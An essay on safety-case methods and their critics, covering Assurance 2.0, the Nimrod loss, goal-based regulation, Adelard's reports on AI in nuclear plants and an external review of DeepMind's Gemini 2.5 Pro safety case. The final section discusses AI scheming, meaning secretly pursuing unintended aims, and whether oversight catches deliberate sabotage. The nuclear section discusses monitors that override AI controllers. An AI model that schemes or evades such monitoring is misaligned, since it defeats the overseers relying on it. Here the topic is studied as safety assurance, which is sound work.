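Each type has a side-condition, an extra claim that must hold for the split to be valid. For example, engineers might argue that a system responds within one second because its three components take at most 0.3 seconds each. The side-condition is that the total response time is the sum of the three, which would be false if one component sometimes had to wait for another. The authors checked the soundness of their approach with PVS, software for mathematical proofs. Engineers using the approach would only have to choose a type and check its side-condition, perhaps with a checklist.

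Writing down the side-condition for each split addresses the problem of the implicit argument, because a reviewer can then see what the split depends on. The side-condition may still be false, and some are very hard to establish, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete.

Bloomfield and Bishop also wanted somewhere to record objections and the replies to them. Putting every challenge into the main diagram would clutter it, so they suggested a separate "meta-case", linked to the main one, to justify how engineers had split the claims and explain why the evidence was credible. Busy reviewers might, however, read only the main case.

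### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and John Rushby developed these ideas further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a revised method that allows only five types of argument step, called building blocks. Decomposition splits a claim and concretion makes one precise. Substitution replaces one claim with another, calculation derives a value from other values, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test report or other evidence. The side-conditions remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby want sub-claims to guarantee the claim above them wherever possible, rather than just make it likely.

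Safety cases now formally treat objections as defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Engineers must search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. They can also ask a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false.

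One of the paper's examples concerns the claim that a test process is sound. Three sub-claims support it:

- The oracle judges test results correctly.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The software under test is the software that will actually run.

The side-condition is that nothing else could undermine the tests. The engineers support the oracle with good results from checking it against the previous version of the system. A reviewer asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and they have changed slightly. This change is an undercutting defeater, because an oracle that misjudges the new requirements could have produced the same good results on the previous version.

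Bloomfield and Rushby measure the strength of evidence e for a claim c as

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Here the two chances are equal, so the evidence is worth nothing. The engineers must test the oracle against the new requirements or show that the changes don't affect it. A traffic light could easily have stayed green, since the engineers did have a good report on the oracle.

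The authors mostly recommend asking informally how much confidence a safety case gives, rather than calculating a number. They had reason to be careful, because Graydon and Holloway had reviewed 12 methods of calculating confidence in an argument and found that all of them could give implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed how they calculate confidence. In 2020 they multiplied the confidence in independent sub-claims, or added up the doubts if a step was less secure. With 20 independent sub-claims at 95 per cent each, multiplication gives only 36 per cent confidence in the top claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low results that depend little on the argument's structure. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. They have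 also added a sixth block, for defeaters.

For independent legs of an argument, the new method multiplies the doubts. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and code analysis gives 90 per cent, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. Their product is 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. The method then multiplies this by the confidence that the legs are diverse and independent, which is a side-condition of the argument. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result is 89.5 per cent.

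The authors conclude that diversity adds little in such a case, but the result is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone. This looks like a flaw in the formula, which assigns no confidence if the legs turn out to be related, even though the tests would still support some. Numbers remain secondary in Assurance 2.0, where the main checks are whether the argument is logically sound and whether it survives objections.

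### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence and completed it less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review of the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*.

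Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The safety case listed a fire hazard involving this duct, but nobody had assessed it properly. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including this one, and did not make clear to its customer how large the gaps were. The ministry's project team later classed the hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

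A better structure would have made some of this harder to hide. The top claim would have depended on a side-condition that engineers had assessed every serious hazard, and each open hazard would have counted as an undefeated objection to it. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. As a leg of the argument, that assumption would have needed its own side-condition, that the aircraft hadn't changed in any way that mattered. That condition was false, because the Nimrod had only had permanent equipment for refuelling in the air since 1989.

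But the people responsible didn't need a new notation to discover that the work was unfinished, because the open hazards were in the documents and the project already had an independent adviser whose job was to challenge them. A team that regards the safety case as paperwork can mark a defeater as resolved as easily as it can class a hazard as tolerable. Habli and his colleagues at York likewise criticise how organisations use safety cases in practice. Haddon-Cave's remedies were mostly about people and habits. He wanted shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment, and he proposed the name "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

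## What the authors concluded for new technologies, and how it applies to AI

Much of Bloomfield and Bishop's argument for safety cases concerns technology without a long record of use, unlike the Nimrod, which had flown for decades. They argue that prescriptive rules work badly in a changing industry and that goals backed by a safety case work better. They made this argument in 2001 with two Civil Aviation Authority staff and repeated most of it, often word for word, in 2010. Both versions cite the Robens report and Lord Cullen's inquiry on the faults of prescriptive regulation.

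### The argument against prescriptive rules

The argument starts with who is responsible for safety. Under prescriptive regulation, a company meets its legal duty by following the rules. If it follows them and an accident still happens, the rules and the people who wrote them seem to be at fault. Safety then looks like the regulator's job, even though the company is legally responsible for it.

Robens made a related complaint in his report, that people saw safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies" (quoted in Ashton's *Reflections on Robens*, 2022). But he was mainly worried that this made people apathetic, not that regulators would be blamed after an accident.

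The Trades Union Congress told Robens's committee that it opposed replacing specific legal requirements with a general duty of care. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, later accused the oil industry of using the language of "modern goal-setting" to resist specific targets and keep its discretion. If nobody challenges how a company uses that discretion, its extra responsibility may have little practical effect. The regulator can also be blamed, because if an installation explodes after the regulator formally accepted its safety case, the regulator will have to explain why it did so.

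Bloomfield and Bishop also argue that prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they may not fit a new design and may even create dangers. For instance, drilling holes for the compulsory rail on a crumbling cliff might make the edge collapse. Robens likewise wanted a safety system that looked "to future possibilities as well as to past experience".

But a good standard contains more than a record of old accidents. Rushby suggests in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the professionals who write a standard in effect construct a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, without writing down the argument. On that view, publishing the argument could also help innovators see which requirements still made sense for their design.

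Prescription can also work well when designs vary little. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* gives the example of American nuclear submarines, where one organisation runs a few classes of similar boats. Offshore platforms differ much more, and many companies operate them.

Bloomfield and Bishop also argue that rules freeze the best practice of the day and may eventually stop companies from adopting something better. Robens reported that regulations under two of the main safety laws took five years on average to get from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen. A goal such as ALARP lasts longer, because what is reasonably practicable changes with the technology. But regulators still need guidance on what evidence shows that a company has met the goal, and that guidance can also go out of date.

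Bloomfield and Bishop also argue that overly restrictive rules can hinder the open markets that international agreements and European directives try to promote. They say such rules can also affect the cost and technical quality of the products on offer. They accept that regulators must still prescribe minimum levels of safety and make sure that different systems can work together.

Penny and colleagues point out that if companies were free to choose their designs, they could rely on any of the many international standards, and the regulator would have to make sure that each gave equal assurance. They suggest that the regulator should define the limits of an acceptable argument and its evidence. This would bring back some prescription about evidence but leave companies free to choose the design.

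Cullen supports the view that prescription isn't enough, but not the view that an industry can do without it. According to Wilkinson, he considered the choice between prescriptive rules and goals and recommended both. Mansfield (1992) also expected goal-setting regulations to supplement the older offshore rules.

### A more cautious version in 2010

The 2010 version differs in a few small but important ways:

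| Subject | 2001 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who seems responsible for safety under prescriptive rules | Safety "is viewed as" the regulator's responsibility | Safety "can be viewed as" the regulator's responsibility |
| Rules in innovative industries | "can prove at best to be inappropriate" | "can prove to be inappropriate" |
| Goal-based regulation | "there are clear benefits" | "there can be clear benefits" |
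| Who can best ensure that a new design is safe | The innovator, "not the regulator" | No such statement |

Bloomfield and Bishop don't explain these changes. The sentence they dropped was the weakest part of the 2001 argument, although two employees of a regulator had put their names to it. An innovator usually understands a new design better than anyone else, but also loses the most if it turns out to be unsafe. Goal-based regulation needs only the weaker claim that the innovator is the best person to explain the design, and somebody else can judge the explanation. The 2010 paper stresses independent assessment to protect against conflicts of interest and "blinkered views".

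By 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop had also become more open about the cost, writing that safety cases are expensive to develop and that engineers need more efficient ways to build them. They still found goal-based cases "very appealing" for innovation, but thought that much work remained to give them a convincing basis.

### A goal-based rule for air traffic software

Penny and colleagues had a practical example in SW01, the Civil Aviation Authority's rule for software in ground-based air traffic systems. Adelard helped to write it, and it was still a draft in 2001. Its overall goal was to reduce the risks from the software to a tolerable level that was also ALARP. The company had to provide arguments and evidence for four things:

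- **Configuration consistency:** all the evidence concerns a known version of the software.
- **Requirements validity:** the safety requirements correctly state what the system needs in order to be safe.
- **Requirements traceability:** engineers can follow each safety requirement into the design and code, and the software's other functions don't interfere with safety.
- **Requirements satisfaction:** the software meets its safety requirements.

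SW01 graded the evidence on five levels, mainly by how critical each function was. The highest levels required a second, independent argument, partly because the authors thought testing could convincingly support only claims of less than about 100,000 hours between failures.

The authors also thought that a regulator should demand more evidence when the solution was new, the requirements were complex or the contractors were inexperienced. But they couldn't find an acceptable way to put these factors into the rule. The gap is awkward, since they recommend this form of regulation partly because it suits new technology.

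They didn't have a long record of SW01 in use, so they drew on several years of experience with the defence standards 00-55 and 00-56. Some contractors had struggled to write reasonable arguments or find convincing evidence. Safety experts were scarce, and the ones contractors hired didn't always know the industry or how the product had been made. Designers often brought them in after finishing the design. Some evidence was no longer available, for example when a company had recorded its product's faults but not its hours of use.

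The authors expected companies to need several years to adapt. They recommended training, software tools and shared examples, but admitted that most real safety cases might be commercially confidential. Nine years later, Bloomfield and Bishop reported that much of the work was still unpublished. A start-up with a new product is likely to face all of these problems, because it has few safety specialists, no operating history and no published safety case for a similar product to learn from.

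### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the best-known critics of safety cases. Her main objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is that they encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A regulator who reads their argument may start to think the same way.

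The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments instead of making the system safe. It gives the Nimrod as an example.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data didn't support it. He isn't neutral, because he helped develop the British offshore regime and later designed Australia's offshore regulator. But Rushby reports that British offshore accidents fell, which also counts against Leveson's statement.

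Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. His answer is a strong regulator that rigorously challenges each case, and he criticises Leveson for giving this too little attention. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Steinzor had raised a similar concern, that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. Safety cases may therefore work less well in a country or industry whose regulator has few experts.

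Habli and colleagues also take confirmation bias seriously, but they reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. His question is fair, since anyone who certifies a product can become too sympathetic to it, but asking it doesn't show that either group is free of bias.

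Leveson and Adelard agree on more than this dispute suggests. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson complains that safety work often starts too late and focuses on compliance instead of building in safety. Bishop and Bloomfield had made much the same complaint about "bolt-on" safety cases in 1998.

There is little evidence about whether safety cases are worth their cost. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that offshore safety cases had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But others questioned whether the benefits justified the cost, and one or two suggested that the expense could make continued operation uneconomic. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits and disadvantages, so its findings are mostly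 about what people in the industry believed.

### Standards, claims and vulnerabilities

Bloomfield and Bishop never proposed to abandon standards. In 2010 they described Adelard's approach as a triangle of three ways to justify a system:

- **Standards:** show that the developers followed accepted standards and guidelines.
- **Claims:** set goals for how the system must behave, and support them with arguments and evidence.
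- **Vulnerabilities:** look for known weaknesses and show that they don't cause a problem in this system.

Engineers can combine all three, which is particularly useful when a system has both off-the-shelf and custom-made parts. For example, the manufacturer of a digital temperature sensor used in a chemical plant might show that it followed IEC 61508, while the plant's engineers argue from test results that the sensor is accurate and fast enough. The engineers might then check whether electrical interference could corrupt its readings. The standard contains little that is specific to this plant, and the engineers' claims might not cover a weakness that nobody thought of when setting them.

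In the triangle, compliance with a standard is evidence, but not a complete safety case. Bloomfield and Bishop's slogan was "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". A careful development process makes evidence about the product more trustworthy, but a regulator also needs to know how the product behaves.

### AI in nuclear plants

The 2010 paper doesn't discuss AI, but Adelard has since applied similar ideas to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned two reports from the company, both dated March 2026, with the authors' names redacted from the title pages. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard expects AI systems to need the same two argument legs as other computers in British nuclear plants, but finds that AI weakens both.

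The production excellence leg relies on good development practice. AI methods change so quickly that any account of good practice may soon be out of date, and Bloomfield and Bishop raised the same objection to prescriptive rules. Even a stable standard might not help much. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement through the design to the code and remove faults along the way. They can't do this with a machine-learning model, because its behaviour comes mainly from its training data. Retraining the model to correct one error may also introduce others.

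Specifying what the model should do is also difficult. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the correct response to every possible input, they could probably write a conventional program to produce it.

Independent checks, the other leg, are also limited. Assessors can still analyse the ordinary code that runs a model, but they can often test the trained model itself only as a black box, by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a model that handles two similar images correctly may still fail on one in between. Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently be shown to match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

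Adelard proposes assuring the whole system around the AI, including its training data, its operators, the equipment it controls and any monitors that can override it. For example, a conventional monitor might keep an AI controller within fixed limits. This resembles the strategy of containing failures in Bishop and Bloomfield's 1995 paper.

A human supervisor is a less dependable safeguard, because supervision works only if the operator can recognise that something is wrong and has time to act. Adelard warns that organisations sometimes include a person mainly as a "liability sink", to take the blame for errors they had little chance of noticing.

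Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades the risk by how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and how easily a monitor or person could detect it:

| AI failures | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The table also shows that the remedy is weakest when an answer is wrong but looks plausible, because a monitor can only stop commands that are obviously wrong. Adelard therefore wants the industry to begin with uses that pose little direct risk, such as predicting when parts need maintenance, and to leave fully autonomous systems until later. It also notes that AI may sometimes reduce the total risk, for instance if a robot enters a dangerous area instead of a person. An unreliable component could then be part of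 an ALARP solution, provided the remaining risk is tolerable.

The route map also suggests that the regulator consider replacing the two legs with a more detailed use of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), together with arguments about specific properties of the system. Adelard has a commercial interest in this suggestion, since CAE is its method. A more detailed structure would show more clearly which claims lack support, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence about how a trained model behaves.

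### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

AI companies have also begun to write safety cases for their general-purpose models. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, including Bloomfield, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months.

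DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in. DeepMind concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause such harm because the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for structuring its argument clearly and for arguing that the model was incapable of the harm, which is easier than proving that the model's aims are good. They also found DeepMind unusually open about possible objections.

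Their criticisms began with the top claim. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case also lacked a model of the system showing whether the claim covered only the AI model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but didn't make clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This was a basic omission, because Bishop and Bloomfield's 1995 definition already tied a safety case to a particular use and setting.

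Barrett and colleagues then looked for counter-examples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had supported this claim partly by arguing that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

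The CrowdStrike incident is a good counterexample to DeepMind's claim as the reviewers state it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents and that its safety case is about deliberate harm. It would then need evidence that normal oversight is better at catching deliberate sabotage than honest mistakes. The safety case promised "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

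They also wrote three countercases. In one, they argue that evidence about a product is never enough for such a critical decision, and that the developer must also show that its processes and organisation are sound. This is consistent with the 2010 triangle, which included standards as well as claims about behaviour, though it may seem to contradict Bloomfield and Bishop's slogan about achievement and effort. DeepMind had relied almost entirely on its model's behaviour. Adding evidence about process would be difficult, though, if Adelard is right that good practice for AI is still unsettled.

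Assurance 2.0 was only partly successful. Two reviewers used its method for weighing evidence and found the exercise useful, but not the results. They didn't publish numerical scores because the probabilities they needed were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

The reviewers judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or intended it only as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Leveson to counter confirmation bias. Such a review will naturally find many faults, and the reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, not just DeepMind's work.

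The reviewers spent four person-months, compared with 50 person-years on the Darlington reactor's software, but they had far less to examine. They had limited contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They recommend that developers publish as much of a safety case as they can and give trusted reviewers controlled access to the rest, with more access for more critical decisions.
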